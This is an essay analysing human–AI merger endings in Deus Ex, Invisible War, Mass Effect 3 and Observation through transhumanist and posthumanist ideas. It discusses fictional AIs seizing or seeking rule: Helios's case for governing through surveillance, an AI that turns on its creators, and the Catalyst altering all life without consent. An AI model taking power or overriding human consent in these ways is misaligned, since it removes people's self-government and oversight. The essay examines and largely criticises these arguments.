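# Transhumanist readings of human–AI merger endings in video games

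## What a merger ending is and the ideas used to read one

Some video games end by merging a human and an artificial intelligence into a single being. In *Deus Ex* (2000), a role-playing shooter about near-future conspiracies, the hero JC Denton can merge with Helios, an AI wired into the world's communications. The pair then rules the earth, which the fan-written Deus Ex Wiki calls "a hopefully benevolent cybernetic dictatorship". In *Mass Effect 3* (2012), the last part of a space-opera trilogy, Commander Shepard can stop the Reapers, a fleet of sentient machines that harvest advanced species, by choosing Synthesis, which blends all organic and synthetic life in the galaxy at once and kills Shepard.

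Players and critics disagree about whether such endings show people surviving powerful AI or giving in to it. The question also arises outside games, because technologists such as Elon Musk and Sam Altman have seriously proposed merging with AI, usually through brain-computer interfaces (devices that carry signals from the brain to a computer, or from a computer to the brain).

In this report, a merger ending is one in which an AI joins with a human mind, or with humanity as a whole, and the two no longer act separately afterwards. The definition leaves open whether the result is good, whether anyone agreed to it and how the technology works, because those are the things people argue about.

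### Hard cases

The two conditions shut out several things that look like mergers, and they let in one that the player never chooses.

| Case | Are a human and an AI both parties? | Do they stop acting separately? | Merger ending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily augmentation | No, there is one mind with new parts | Does not arise | No |
| Uploading | Not necessarily | Does not arise | No |
| Control (*Mass Effect 3*) | Yes | No, one commands and the other obeys | No, but it is close |
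| The Omar (*Deus Ex: Invisible War*) | No, every member began as a human | Yes, among themselves | No |
| *Observation* | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Shepard dies at the start of *Mass Effect 2*, and a laboratory rebuilds the body two years later. *Posthuman = Postgender?* (2014), a scholarly article on the series, describes the rebuilt Shepard as more synthetic than organic but finds no apparent change in character or identity. This is augmentation rather than a merger, because the rebuilding added no second mind. Uploading, which means copying a mind into a computer, falls outside the definition for the same reason, though an uploaded copy could later merge with an AI.

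The Control ending is harder to classify. Megan Crouse, writing about *Mass Effect* for Den of Geek, describes the Reapers in this ending as submitting to Shepard's "god-like will", though it is strictly a copy of Shepard's mind that commands them. Someone who thinks that perfect obedience leaves no second agent could reasonably call this a merger. But the Reapers remain a fleet under orders, and *Mass Effect 3* offers Control and Synthesis as rival options. Defining both as mergers would obscure the choice the player is making.

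The Omar, from the 2003 sequel to *Deus Ex*, are black-market traders who have heavily modified their bodies and share a hive mind. Whatever is disturbing about them does not come from AI. People can apparently lose themselves in a larger mind without merging with an AI, so when a merger ending seems sinister, some of the unease may be about joining minds at all.

In *Observation* (2019), by the Scottish studio No Code, the player controls SAM, the AI that runs a space station, and works with the medical officer Emma Fisher. According to Giant Bomb's account of the plot, an alien entity in the form of a black hexagon draws SAM and Emma to Saturn. It has apparently used SAM to kill most of the crew, and Emma finally surrenders to it willingly. She and SAM wake in a forest as one person, and almost the first thing the new being experiences is an order reading "Bring Them". Both conditions hold,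 so this is a merger ending, but an outside party brings the merger about and the player cannot refuse it, since Gamepressure's *Observation Guide* lists only one ending.

### Earlier fiction

Film and fiction used merger endings before these games did. In *Star Trek: The Motion Picture* (1979), the officer Willard Decker chooses to merge with V'Ger, a lost space probe that has become sentient, and they become a new form of life that disappears into space, leaving Earth safe. In William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), a hired hacker helps two AIs escape the limits their owners set and fuse into one superintelligence. In the film *Ghost in the Shell* (1995), based on Masamune Shirow's manga, the cyborg police officer Motoko Kusanagi merges with the Puppet Master, a program that has become self-aware, and wakes as someone who is neither of them.

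*Neuromancer* does not meet the definition because its human protagonist only helps two AIs merge with each other. Decker's merger in *Star Trek: The Motion Picture* easily meets it, but requires nothing of anyone else, since he volunteers and the being he becomes then leaves. The mergers in the games affect bystanders much more. JC Denton's in *Deus Ex* creates a ruler who stays, and Shepard's choice in *Mass Effect 3* alters every living creature in the galaxy.

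### Transhumanism and critical posthumanism

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond the limits of the human body and mind. The movement's own *Transhumanist Declaration* (Humanity+, 2009) lists ageing, cognitive shortcomings, involuntary suffering and confinement to Earth among the limits to overcome. In *Transhumanist Values*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom adds the goal of greater control over our own lives. He also says that transhumanism does not entail optimism about technology, because people could misuse the same capabilities. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology describes transhumanism as a largely American and secular project whose proponents expect a technologically enhanced, "computational" form to succeed the present human one.

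Transhumanists disagree about politics. Ferrando (2013), in *Posthumanism, Transhumanism, Antihumanism, Metahumanism, and New Materialisms*, separates a libertarian wing, which trusts the free market to protect a right to enhancement, from a democratic wing, which wants equal access for everyone. The Synthesis ending would split them because rich and poor receive the upgrade on the same day, but no one can decline it.

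According to *The Ethics and Literature of Cybernetic Posthumanism, Transhumanism and the Technological Other* (Baelo-Allué, 2026), joining a mind to a machine seems possible partly because of ideas from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century science of communication and control in machines and living things. Norbert Wiener, its best-known founder, observed that the body's matter is constantly replaced while the person persists, and concluded that a person is more a pattern than matter. A pattern can be sent as a message, so in principle a different receiver could continue it. Transhumanists embraced this reasoning. If it is sound, a human pattern and a machine's pattern are at least the same kind of thing, and combining them is an engineering problem.

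Critical posthumanists reject the step. They accept that the self can change, but hold that it lives in a body and a material world. Baelo-Allué cites the literary scholar Katherine Hayles, who in 1999 hoped for a posthuman future that used information technology without "fantasies of unlimited power and disembodied immortality".

The disagreement over the body is part of a larger one between transhumanism and critical posthumanism, a school of thought that questions the idea of a fixed, separate, self-governing human being and has no programme of enhancement. In *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, Herbrechter (2026) focuses on what comes after *humanism* and declines to predict what will replace humans. He criticises the belief that people are exceptional, different in their very being from animals and technological objects. On this view, transhumanists keep the humanist idea of the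 human and add technological enhancements. Ferrando calls their position "ultra-humanism".

Transhumanists and posthumanists both use the word "posthuman", but the term is ambiguous. Negro (2025) explains in *The Surprising Convergence of Transhumanism and Posthumanism* that it can mean a new kind of being or a new way of understanding the world that replaces the category "human". A critic who calls an ending posthuman may therefore be talking about the characters' bodies or about the categories the audience thinks in.

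A transhumanist would judge Synthesis by whether it makes people healthier, cleverer and more in control of their lives. It seems to do the first two but not the third, since someone else has altered them without asking. *Posthuman = Postgender?* judges the ending by a different standard and calls it a "radically posthumanist alternative", because blending all life dissolves the opposition between self and other, along with the gender norms built on it. By that standard, a modest improvement in everyone's health would hardly matter. The article criticises the ending for showing little of this change on screen, where the same character models return with new eye colours and circuit lines on their skin. Herbrechter complains more generally that mainstream science fiction tends to take back its radical ideas at the end.

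So the two schools can both like Synthesis, or both dislike it, and still be disagreeing.

### What a merger might prevent and what it might cost

AI risk is the danger that advanced AI will make humans extinct, dominate them or make them irrelevant. Extinction is the plainest of these fears, and the Reapers threaten it in *Mass Effect 3*. Under domination, people survive but an AI rules them. Irrelevance can happen without conquest, as machines become better than people at everything important and human decisions gradually stop making a difference.

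A merger that deals with one of these dangers may not address the others. Synthesis prevents extinction by ending the harvest. The Helios ending saves JC Denton from irrelevance but leaves everyone else with a ruler who is half AI. The enemies in *Deus Ex* are largely human, a billionaire and several secret societies, so that merger is more a remedy for bad human government than for anything AI might do. In *Observation*, it is hard to name a danger that Emma and SAM escape by joining, except perhaps death on Saturn, where the bodies of other Emmas lie around them.

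The opposing consideration is autonomy, a word people use to mean at least three things. The first is collective self-government, in which people make the rules they live under. In *Choice*, a 2008 MobyGames forum thread, worldwideweird rejected the Helios ending of *Deus Ex* because a benevolent dictator "is still a dictator". The critic who replayed the game for Rock Paper Shotgun's *Is Deus Ex Still The Best Game Ever?* chose that ending because "It felt right", reasoning that a truly benevolent dictatorship would be the fairest government if it were possible. They agree about what the ending does but disagree about whether self-government has any value once a good enough ruler is available, and no further detail of the plot could settle that.

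Consent, meaning that nobody changes you without your agreement, is a separate matter. Giant Bomb's essay on *Observation* suggests that humans facing a far more advanced intelligence might be in the position of a dog with cancer. The dog cannot understand chemotherapy and so cannot agree to it, but her owner takes her to the vet without hesitation because the treatment may save her life. The comparison fits endings like Synthesis less well, because people can ask what a treatment is for and refuse it, and the inhabitants of the galaxy could have done both if anyone had asked them. The problem also arises outside mergers. As Crouse notes, *Mass Effect 2* gives the player no choice about whether Shepard becomes part machine.

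Another consideration is whether the person who merges remains the one who decides and acts. In *Observation*, somebody gets up and walks out of the forest, but it is unclear whether Emma is deciding anything. The order to bring others suggests that the hexagon may be deciding for her.

Consent, survival as a separate agent, and political power do not always go together in a merger ending. JC Denton consents to his merger but may not survive it as a separate agent. The people he goes on to govern keep their own minds and bodies but lose their say in politics. Under Synthesis, nobody consents, but as far as anyone can tell, the galaxy's peoples could still hold elections.

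Critical posthumanists object to this way of judging what a merger takes away. Ferrando writes that her school does not approach the human "as an autonomous agent" but as part of an extensive system of relations. If nobody was ever a wholly separate decider, a merger takes away less than it seems to. This objection has some merit, but it addresses only the question of who acts. A person who is part of such a system can still lose a vote or object to surgery. Herbrechter warns against equating individuality with individualism or personal freedom. A critical posthumanist can therefore doubt the ideal of the self-made, self-ruling individual and still care when a particular person ceases to exist.

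### Reading an ending as advocacy or as critique

A merger ending can be read as advocacy, meaning that it presents merging as something people ought to want, or as critique, meaning that it presents merging in a way that makes them doubt this. Critics draw on much the same evidence for both readings: what the player sees afterwards, who recommends the merger in the story, how the other options turn out, and what the writers have said they intended.

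A happy merger is weaker evidence of approval in a game with three or four endings than in a film, because the game offers it as only one of the possible outcomes. *Posthuman = Postgender?* uses the critic Adam Roberts's distinction between science fiction in which the alien intruder is destroyed to restore normal life and science fiction in which contact changes both sides. *Mass Effect 3* lets the player choose either plot in its last few minutes, through the endings called Destroy and Synthesis.

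The same footage can support opposite readings. *Posthuman = Postgender?* points out that only the Synthesis ending shows the human pilot Joker and the ship's AI, EDI, facing the future together on an unknown planet, like a new Adam and Eve, which looks like a blessing. A critic for Input describes Synthesis as assimilating all races into one and calls the choice "morally identical" to what the Reapers had been doing. The first reading gives most weight to the closing image, while the second focuses on the act that produced it. An earlier experiment in the series also supports the second reading, because linking a mathematical genius's brain to an advanced computer creates a hybrid that nobody can control. The ending itself gives readers little evidence. Uncanny Magazine's *Trash Fantasias, or Why Mass Effect 3's Ending Was Bad Actually* calls it "infamously minimalist", and Crouse reports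 that many players saw hardly any difference between the options except the colour of the light.

Approving of a particular merger is also far from advocating transhumanism. Shepard chooses while a fleet is exterminating whole species, and many people would accept in that emergency what they would otherwise refuse. Transhumanists want enhancement even when there is no emergency. A story in which a merger goes horribly wrong doesn't necessarily reject transhumanism either. Bostrom grants that people could misuse these technologies, so a transhumanist could have written such a story as a warning about how not to merge.

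## Merging in order to govern: the Helios ending of Deus Ex

*Deus Ex* takes place in 2052, during a man-made plague called the Gray Death. The only treatment is scarce, and the trillionaire Bob Page uses it to blackmail officials. Page leads Majestic 12, a secret society that split from the Illuminati and now controls much of the United Nations.

JC Denton begins the game working for Page without knowing it. He is a new agent of UNATCO, the UN's anti-terrorist force, and microscopic machines in his body give him unusual physical abilities. He is a clone of his brother Paul, who has secretly joined the rebels they are both supposed to be hunting. JC eventually defects too. Majestic 12 tries to kill JC, but he escapes from its prison with the help of an AI called Daedalus.

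Morgan Everett, the leader of the Illuminati, designed Daedalus to replace an older global surveillance system and search the world's intercepted messages for subversive content. In dialogue collected on the Deus Ex Wiki, Everett says Daedalus turned on Majestic 12 through "a pattern-matching error", having classified the group as terrorists. Page responds with Icarus, a modified version he expects to control. Everett gets JC to release Daedalus onto the US military's network so that it can fight back, but the two programs fuse into a new AI, Helios, as Page had wanted all along.

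### Three plans for the world

The last mission takes JC to Area 51 in Nevada, where one underground hub carries all the world's electronic communications. His advisers all want Page stopped, but they disagree about what to do with the hub, and therefore about who will run the world afterwards.

Tracer Tong, a scientist allied with a Hong Kong triad, wants JC to destroy it. PC Gamer's *The Deus Ex decision* quotes him arguing that "as long as technology has a global reach", someone will use it to control everybody, and that removing Page would only make room for the next person. He hopes for a dark age of city-states and craftsmen, with "government on a scale comprehensible to its citizens". To do this, the player cuts off coolant to the base's reactors, disables the failsafe and sets off a meltdown that destroys Page and Helios. The game then closes with a line from the poet Kahlil Gibran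 that ends "today we kneel only to truth".

Everett wants to keep the hub. *Deus Ex/Conversation Comments*, a page on the unused-game-material wiki The Cutting Room Floor, records him telling JC to kill Page but "preserve the power apparatus" so that the two of them can rule the world together. When JC asks whether it isn't time to end the tyranny for everyone, Everett answers that there is "such a thing as a compassionate conspiracy". The player shuts down the four reactors that power the shields around Page, then throws a switch that kills him. The closing quotation is Satan's line from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, "Better to reign in hell, than serve in heaven".

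Helios wants JC to connect it fully to the network and then merge with it. GameBanshee's walkthrough *Merge with Helios AI Ending* calls this the easiest ending, and the player mostly runs errands for the AI. The player finds a door code beside a dead body, crosses an electrified room and uses a login from Helios to open the way to the Aquinas router, which directs the hub's traffic. Another login from Helios, with the username "icarus" and the password "panopticon", switches the primary router on. The panopticon was Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one unseen guard could watch every inmate. JC then walks back through the base to Helios.

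A critic at Rock Paper Shotgun remembered choosing an ending by clicking one of three lines of dialogue. When he replayed the game, he found that he had to complete a number of tasks in "a huge, meandering level". A player who chooses Helios therefore has to work towards that ending and has plenty of time to reconsider.

After the merger, the game quotes Voltaire, "If there were no God, it would be necessary to invent Him." In *The Same Wound, Two Outcomes*, the essayist nulltheorem traces the line to a verse letter of 1768. There Voltaire defends belief in God because it restrains criminals and gives oppressive kings something to fear. The quotation suits the ending well if the merged JC is a higher power who keeps rulers honest, but less well if he is the ruler, because then nobody is above him.

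### Bob Page wants the same merger

Page is at Area 51 because he means to merge with Helios himself. JC finds him wired into a computer, with the preparations well advanced. A fan's annotated edition of the game's text files, titled *Deus Ex*, includes a technician's report that Page "wants to be interfaced with Helios immediately after final testing". The technician isn't sure this is a good idea but defers to the doctors. Another document, apparently by a terrified member of staff, reads "Page is God. He is the God we made". In the opening scene, Page himself promises an associate that they will be kings, "Or better than kings. Gods."

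Helios has two candidates to merge with, and the player's decision includes choosing between them. Helios prefers JC, telling him, "I do not wish to wait for Bob Page." In *Beyond Choices*, an undergraduate thesis on the game, Davtyan (2024) attributes this preference to the goal of creating a utopia, which Helios inherited from Daedalus.

Page's presence makes the merger look better. Tom Francis, one of several writers who defend their choices in the PC Gamer article, ends his case for merging with "Better me than Everett or Page". He may well be right, but he is only comparing candidates for the position, and a position that would be catastrophic in Page's hands is dangerous to create even if somebody decent takes it first.

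The developers considered a fourth ending in which JC would have sided with Page and Majestic 12, but dropped it for lack of time. According to the Deus Ex Wiki, Page's offer to give JC control of Europe is a remnant of that ending. The final enemy in another early design was an AI called Ada. In a design document quoted on the wiki, she wants to become a "benevolent" world dictator, and the sceptical quotation marks are the designers' own. But the earliest concept for the game already let JC merge with a similar AI, Adam. The team seems to have thought of the machine dictator as both an enemy and a possible partner well before Helios existed.

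### Helios's argument

Helios makes its case to JC in two conversations. Reduced to its premises, it runs as follows:

1. Human rulers are corrupt, because they are ambitious.
2. A machine connected to everything can know what everyone needs.
3. The machine lacks an understanding of people.
4. A human partner can supply that understanding.
5. So the machine and a human partner should rule together.

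When JC suggests that a person's ambition must lie behind the plan, Helios replies, in Davtyan's paraphrase, that it has no ambition. It says that human ambition has had destructive results throughout history, and that its own lack of ambition qualifies it to govern. In nulltheorem's summary, Helios also argues that people invented checks and balances because they recognised that they were unfit to govern themselves without them. It considers itself a more advanced machine for the same purpose.

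The plot encourages pessimism about rulers, but Page, Everett and the head of UNATCO are all unelected as well as human. The story is good evidence against unaccountable rulers, and so against rule by Helios, which would also be unaccountable.

The point about checks and balances also counts against Helios. If people divided power because they trusted nobody with all of it, the obvious lesson is to keep it divided, and Helios needs a reason to be the exception. Its reason is that it wants nothing for itself. Yet it doesn't want to wait for Page, it wants to administer the world, and Daedalus had already broken JC out of prison as part of its own plans. Perhaps Helios means only that it doesn't enjoy power for its own sake. That would be somewhat reassuring, but rulers who sincerely wanted to improve the world have also done plenty of harm.

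JC answers that democratic competition is valuable even when messy, because people work through their disagreements in the process. Neither persuades the other, and JC leaves saying he will think about it. Tony Ellis, who also wrote for the PC Gamer article, is blunter: "I want human beings to control human destiny." But Ellis chose the Illuminati. Under Everett's plan, a few people would control human destiny and nearly everyone else would have no say. Evidently a player can object to rule by a machine without wanting self-government.

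**Can a machine know what everyone needs?** Helios has extraordinary access to people's communications. A scientist explains that a machine at Area 51 detects all internet use, and Everett says a small piece of Daedalus's code runs on every communication device on the planet. But Helios mostly receives what people write, say and buy. Someone's messages might show that she is ill but not whether she would rather have an operation or be left alone.

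The history of Daedalus is also a reason to be wary of a machine's conclusions. According to the Deus Ex Wiki, its masters labelled so many groups terrorists merely for resisting them that the category lost its proper meaning and eventually fitted Majestic 12 too. Players welcome this because it saves JC's life. But the next group to fit the pattern could be harmless, and by then the system would control the police.

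Helios tells JC, "With human understanding and network access, we can administrate the world". This sounds as if it knows everything about people except what it is like to be one. Francis thinks Helios instead lacks desire. It is sentient enough to want something but doesn't know what, and it needs somebody to work out what is good and bad. In a similar reading, nulltheorem argues that Helios cannot want the right things, and quotes its description of its own existence as "Pure. Disconnected. Alone. Stagnant."

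It matters a great deal whether Helios lacks knowledge or values. A ruler who lacks knowledge can ask people questions without merging with any of them. If Helios lacks values, it has to get them from someone, and that person will determine what the government of the whole world is for. In that case, Helios would also have been wrong to claim that it could know what everyone needs, because knowing this requires judging what matters in people's lives, which it couldn't yet do.

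Helios asks strangely little of JC, considering how much depends on his character. Davtyan played the game twice to see what difference the player's conduct makes. In one playthrough, his JC killed a rebel commander who had surrendered, killed another man who was trying to tell him the truth about UNATCO, and left his brother Paul to die. Davtyan calls this version "more machine than man". In the other, JC mostly avoided lethal force and stayed to defend Paul. Other characters treat the two versions differently, but Helios will merge with either, because the ending depends on what the player does at Area 51.

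Francis argues that a dictator can go wrong only through stupidity or evil, and that "Helios isn't stupid and I'm not evil". Everyone else would have to trust him on this. Even if JC is kind, he is one man, whom Majestic 12 created for its own purposes and who has spent the whole game as an agent or a fugitive. He could stop Helios from being heartless, but it is harder to believe that he could tell it what a farmer in a country he has never visited would want.

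Even if Helios and JC together would govern better than anyone else, it may not follow that they should rule. An accountant may understand a client's money much better than she does, but he still can't spend it without asking her. Similarly, people who value collective self-government think a community is entitled to make its own rules even when somebody else would make better ones. This is the basis of worldwideweird's complaint that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. The complaint is about the arrangement itself, so no improvement in Helios's abilities or JC's morals could answer it.

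There is also the practical objection that a good ruler might change or break, which Francis's list of what can go wrong leaves out. On the MobyGames thread, St. Martyne imagined a bug driving the merged being mad, and Davtyan asks how JC and Helios will ensure that their decisions keep serving people's well-being. Elections let people remove a bad ruler without a war, even if they are not an especially good way of finding the wisest one. Under Helios, people would struggle even to organise a protest, since they would have to do it on Helios's own network.

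Together, these replies seem to show that the argument doesn't prove the pair ought to rule. Merging might still be JC's best choice that night, with Everett and Tong as the alternatives, and most defenders of the merger support it on those grounds.

### The best hope, a good dictator or a warning about surveillance

Players who choose the merger tend to admit that it creates a dictatorship. On the same MobyGames thread, a player called vedder liked it best for the chance to become "a benevolent dictator type of being". Another, Donatello, considered Tong's plan but concluded that history would start all over again. The Rock Paper Shotgun critic had chosen Tong at 22. Fifteen years later he thought that cutting off the world's communications would "damn billions to misery and death", and chose Helios. Fans on TV Tropes' *YMMV / Deus Ex* add that JC has just helped to find a cure for the plague,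 which Tong doesn't mention, and that nobody could distribute it in time after a blackout.

The most hopeful interpretation is nulltheorem's. The essay compares Helios with AM, the supercomputer in Harlan Ellison's story *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream* (1967), which has killed almost everyone and keeps five people alive to torture them. Both are enormously capable but have no connection to human values. AM responded with hatred, whereas Helios looked for a human and waited for him to decide. On this interpretation, the merger is promising because JC argues back, which shows that he has the values Helios lacks. The essay still calls the ending "a near miss", because in the first conversation Helios gives orders and treats human freedom as a problem to solve.

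The University of Warwick's *Non Linear Narratives, a Deus Ex Machina?*, an article on the game's branching story, opens with Helios's promise that "we can choose to lead humanity away from this darkness". The promise is attractive, but Helios is the one proposing the merger. Even if JC does give Helios a conscience, this would make it a better ruler without changing the position of the people it rules.

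Others read the ending as a warning about surveillance, and much in the game supports them. Everett keeps an AI called Morpheus, a prototype of the system that became Daedalus, in a locked room of his house. A player who finds it can hear it explain religion. "The need to be observed and understood was once satisfied by God," it says in lines collected on the Deus Ex Wiki, and data-mining can now do the same. "God was a dream of good government." It also tells JC that people will soon have their God and will make it with their own hands, which the wiki's editors read as foreshadowing the Helios ending. After this, the Voltaire quotation is rather chilling, because the god that people have had to invent is a machine for watching and judging them.

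The annotated *Deus Ex* reproduces an in-game essay on freedom by Anna Navarre, one of JC's colleagues at UNATCO. She argues that "every citizen of the world must be placed under surveillance", with cameras at every intersection and computers analysing every call and letter. She thinks this would make people freer, because they could walk alone at night and sleep with their doors open. Most players will distrust the essay, especially once they learn whom UNATCO serves. But Helios would govern through the same kind of surveillance, so a defender of the merger has to make an argument quite close to Navarre's.

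The defender can reply that Helios would read people's messages in order to help them, whereas Majestic 12 reads them in order to control them. That difference is real while it lasts, but Tong holds that it never lasts, and only his plan destroys the apparatus. The warning about surveillance therefore seems to fit the game's text best, but it doesn't make the merger the wrong choice, since Everett would keep the apparatus too and Tong's way of removing it would kill a great many people.

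### How Invisible War changes the ending

*Deus Ex: Invisible War* (2003) is set about twenty years later. Its designers combined all three endings of the first game instead of choosing one as the true ending. According to the official guide, quoted on the Deus Ex Wiki, JC destroyed the communications network, merged with Helios and intended to work with the Illuminati to rebuild society. The director, Harvey Smith, thought this combination was more interesting than any single ending.

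None of the plans works as promised. The blackout causes a worldwide economic disaster called the Collapse, and according to PC Gamer the self-governing communities Tong hoped for never appear. Corporations take over instead, protecting the rich in enclaves while the poor live in slums outside. The Illuminati survive by secretly running the world's two main rival powers, the World Trade Organization (WTO) and a religious movement called the Order, so that people are too busy taking sides to notice who controls both. The merger also goes wrong, leaving JC and Helios in something like a coma.

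The player is now Alex D, a trainee security agent who turns out to be another Denton clone and finds JC in a hideout in Antarctica. The Cutting Room Floor's *Notes:Deus Ex* reproduces an early script for the game, some of which never reached players. In the script, the two have a long conversation, and JC says he had been "incomplete, fragmented, vulnerable". His scientists tried to perfect the technology on Paul, who nearly died and had to go into cryogenic storage. Alex's body was among the first to accept the full alteration, along with those of a few other trainees, and Alex completes the merger by passing its design on to JC. JC's chief scientist is Tracer Tong, who had once wanted to blow Helios up.

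This weakens the argument Helios made in the first game. Helios was right that it needed a human partner, but merging with one was much harder than it had implied, and for twenty years the world got no benefit from either of them.

JC now plans to spread the alteration to the whole human race from a laboratory under Liberty Island. He expects people with "lucid, knowledgable, emotionally sound" minds to need a very different kind of government. Helios will then take over all legislative, executive and judicial work worldwide, guided by everyone's opinions on major laws, which it will check at least daily. JC calls this a "pure democracy".

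The plan deals with one of the worst weaknesses in the original argument, which is that JC alone could never tell Helios what billions of strangers want. Under the plan, they will tell it themselves. Before the merger JC defended democratic institutions against Helios, but in the draft he finds the West's pride in its separate agencies and jurisdictions "comical". It is hard to tell whether Helios convinced him or altered him. Chad Dumier, who leads the WTO and the Illuminati, warns Alex that the AI has "long since devoured" JC, but fans at TV Tropes say the game disproves this.

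It is less clear how far everyone else would merge. In the draft, JC says that every enhanced mind will be able to merge with the AI, but he scales this back when Alex compares it to the Omar, the sequel's hive-minded traders. He then says people would use special terminals, like "very advanced voting booths in every home", and otherwise live as before. PC Gamer describes the plan as connecting everyone in "a shared consciousness". If people only use terminals, JC is still the only person who has merged, and everyone else has a government that listens to them unusually closely. A shared consciousness would be much closer to a merger of the whole species.

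### Is being known the same as governing yourself?

"Sounds like enlightened despotism to me," Alex says. JC's defenders can reply that an ordinary election reduces people's views to one mark on a ballot every few years, and politicians have to guess what it meant. If self-government means that the laws reflect what people want, a system that learned everyone's views on every major law would be better at it than any parliament. It would give a slum-dweller's views the same weight as an executive's, and no billionaire could buy it. Dumier tells Alex that the average citizen in a society of billions is never free, partly because each person is so small beside the government, a problem JC at least proposes to address.

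JC also borrows an argument about law from Alexis de Tocqueville, the nineteenth-century French writer on American democracy. Human lawmakers rely on general rules because they can't examine every case. Tocqueville thought God had no need for generalities, since he sees each person individually. JC claims that Helios could govern the same way, understanding everyone in detail and never applying a rule to someone it doesn't fit.

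The opposite answer is that JC's plan would replace self-government, however well it worked. A person who governs herself makes decisions, and a reading of her attitudes is only information about her. People often change their views when they have to defend them or trade away something they want, but under JC's plan nobody has to argue. Helios would also have to decide what everyone's attitudes meant as a whole, and because it would be the legislature, the executive and the courts, no independent body could check its conclusion.

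JC makes the problem worse by planning to improve people's minds before consulting them. He may be right that healthier minds would choose better, but a government deserves much less credit for obeying people's wishes if it has already decided what a sound mind is and given one to everybody. Alex comes close to this objection by asking whether putting everyone on antidepressants would be freedom. JC replies that a poor child is not free either when a rich one gets training and genetic enhancement. That is a fair criticism of the existing world, but it doesn't answer Alex's question.

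Tocqueville is an awkward ally here too, because later in the same volume he warned of a mild and protective government that would look after its citizens so thoroughly that they remained children. General laws also have advantages that JC ignores. People can know them in advance, and a ruler who must apply the same rule to everybody will find it harder to single out an enemy. The secret ballot offers similar protection, but votes couldn't stay secret from a government that reads minds.

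Tong's old plan was for a government small enough for its citizens to understand, whereas JC wants one powerful enough to understand them, which they would have to trust much as believers trust God. When Alex asks about people who don't want anyone looking into their minds, JC answers, "Upon consideration, you will see that this arrangement is for the best," treating his prediction that people will consent as though they already had.

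According to PC Gamer, the ending in which Alex helps JC seems to lead to a perfect society. TV Tropes reports that players still debate whether Helios delivers the "first true democracy" it promises or has simply taken total control.

The two answers would have different practical consequences if a majority wanted to get rid of Helios. If their wish were enough to switch it off, they would still be governing themselves, with Helios as an unusual kind of civil service. In the draft, Alex asks what will happen if some of the world's ten billion people resist. JC replies that they "will recognize true equality", and asks for help in rescuing Paul.

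## Merging in order to end conflict: the Synthesis ending of Mass Effect 3

Synthesis is meant to end a war, and the case for it depends on a theory about why machines and the people who build them fight each other. It makes nobody a ruler, whereas Helios proposes to merge with JC Denton so that the two of them can govern.

*Mass Effect 3* takes place in 2186, when humans and many alien species travel between the stars through the mass relays, a network of ancient devices they found. The Reapers put the relays there as bait, so that each new civilisation would develop quickly and predictably. About every 50,000 years, the Reapers wake in the empty space between galaxies, harvest every advanced species and leave the primitive ones to take their place.

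The player learns very little about the Reapers' motives for most of the trilogy. "You represent chaos. We represent order," a Reaper says in a speech quoted on the Mass Effect Wiki, adding that without the Reapers "organics are doomed". The series uses "organics" for evolved living things and "synthetics" for machines that think.

The species allied against the Reapers build the Crucible, a weapon whose plans have passed from one doomed civilisation to the next. Nobody is sure what it will do, and it lacks a part called the Catalyst. At the end of the game, a badly wounded Shepard reaches the Citadel, the space station that housed the galaxy's government, and finds that the Catalyst is an AI that controls the Reapers. It looks like a small boy whom Shepard failed to save on Earth.

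### Four ways to answer the Catalyst

The Catalyst says the harvest was its solution to a problem, and that Shepard's arrival proves the solution no longer works. The Crucible has opened new possibilities, but the Catalyst can't carry them out itself. In *Mass Effect 3* with the Extended Cut, a free expansion from June 2012, the Catalyst describes three ways to use the weapon, and Shepard can also refuse them all.

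| Choice | What happens to the galaxy | What happens to Shepard | What the Catalyst thinks of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy | All synthetics die, friendly ones included | Usually dies, but can survive if the player has prepared well enough | "The peace won't last" |
| Control | The Reapers obey Shepard | The body dissolves, but the thoughts and memories continue | It does "not look forward to being replaced" but would accept it |
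| Synthesis | All organic and synthetic life blends | Dies | "The ideal solution" |
| Refusal | The Reapers win the war | Dies with everyone else | The cycle will continue |

If Shepard refuses, a later civilisation still defeats the Reapers. It uses the warning that Liara T'Soni, a scientist in Shepard's crew, left in time capsules containing the Crucible's plans and a record of the war. But every advanced species now alive dies first, so a player who rejects the Catalyst's reasoning can act on that only by letting them die.

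### What Synthesis does

To choose Synthesis, Shepard jumps into the Crucible's beam. The Catalyst says Shepard's "organic energy" will break down and disperse, setting off a chain reaction that gives all life a new framework, or a new kind of DNA. It adds that organics will integrate fully with technology and synthetics will finally understand organics. The Catalyst says it tried something similar before, but failed because the organics "were not ready".

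Players who finished the game in March 2012 saw very little of the result, but they did see the mass relays explode, which happened whichever option they chose. According to Windows Central's *Mass Effect 3's ending revisited*, the series had already established that an exploding relay would obliterate any habitable planet within range. By that rule, billions would have died at the start of the new age of peace.

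The Extended Cut fixes this problem. VideoGamer noted when it came out that the relays are now damaged instead of destroyed, and that the biggest addition is a series of still pictures after the final scene. Each ending has its own narrator, and Fextralife's *Extended Cut* lists EDI, the AI of Shepard's ship, as the narrator for Synthesis. She says the Reapers have stopped attacking of their own accord, are helping to rebuild, and are sharing what they know of the civilisations they harvested. She also wonders whether people may eventually overcome death. EDI is sympathetic but not neutral, because Destroy would have killed her.

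The pictures depend on the player's earlier choices. If the quarians and the geth have made peace, they appear working together, and the quarians no longer need their sealed suits. The krogan, a warlike species, recover from the genophage, a genetic weapon that two other species used to limit their numbers. This happens even if Shepard secretly sabotaged the cure.

### The Catalyst's argument

The Catalyst's case for Synthesis depends on four claims:

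1. Organics will always build synthetics, because they want to improve their own lives.
2. Synthetics will always surpass their makers and, unless someone intervenes, destroy them.
3. The two sides fight because they are different kinds of being.
4. If nobody is purely organic or purely synthetic any more, the fighting will end.

The game supports well the claim that people will keep building thinking machines. *Mass Effect 3 (Leviathan DLC)*, an expansion from August 2012, introduces the Leviathans, who made the Catalyst. They once ruled the galaxy by controlling the minds of other species, who paid them tribute. These species kept building machines that wiped them out, and, as one Leviathan says, "Tribute does not flow from a dead race." The Leviathans responded by building an intelligence to preserve life "at any cost". It studied the problem, then turned on them and made the first Reaper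 out of their bodies. The Leviathans had seen machines destroy one species after another, but they still built one themselves because they thought of it as another tool.

By Shepard's time, the quarians have built the geth, and Cerberus, a human-supremacist organisation, has built EDI. The Catalyst's doubt about Destroy is reasonable, because Destroy would kill these machines without making anyone less inclined to build new ones.

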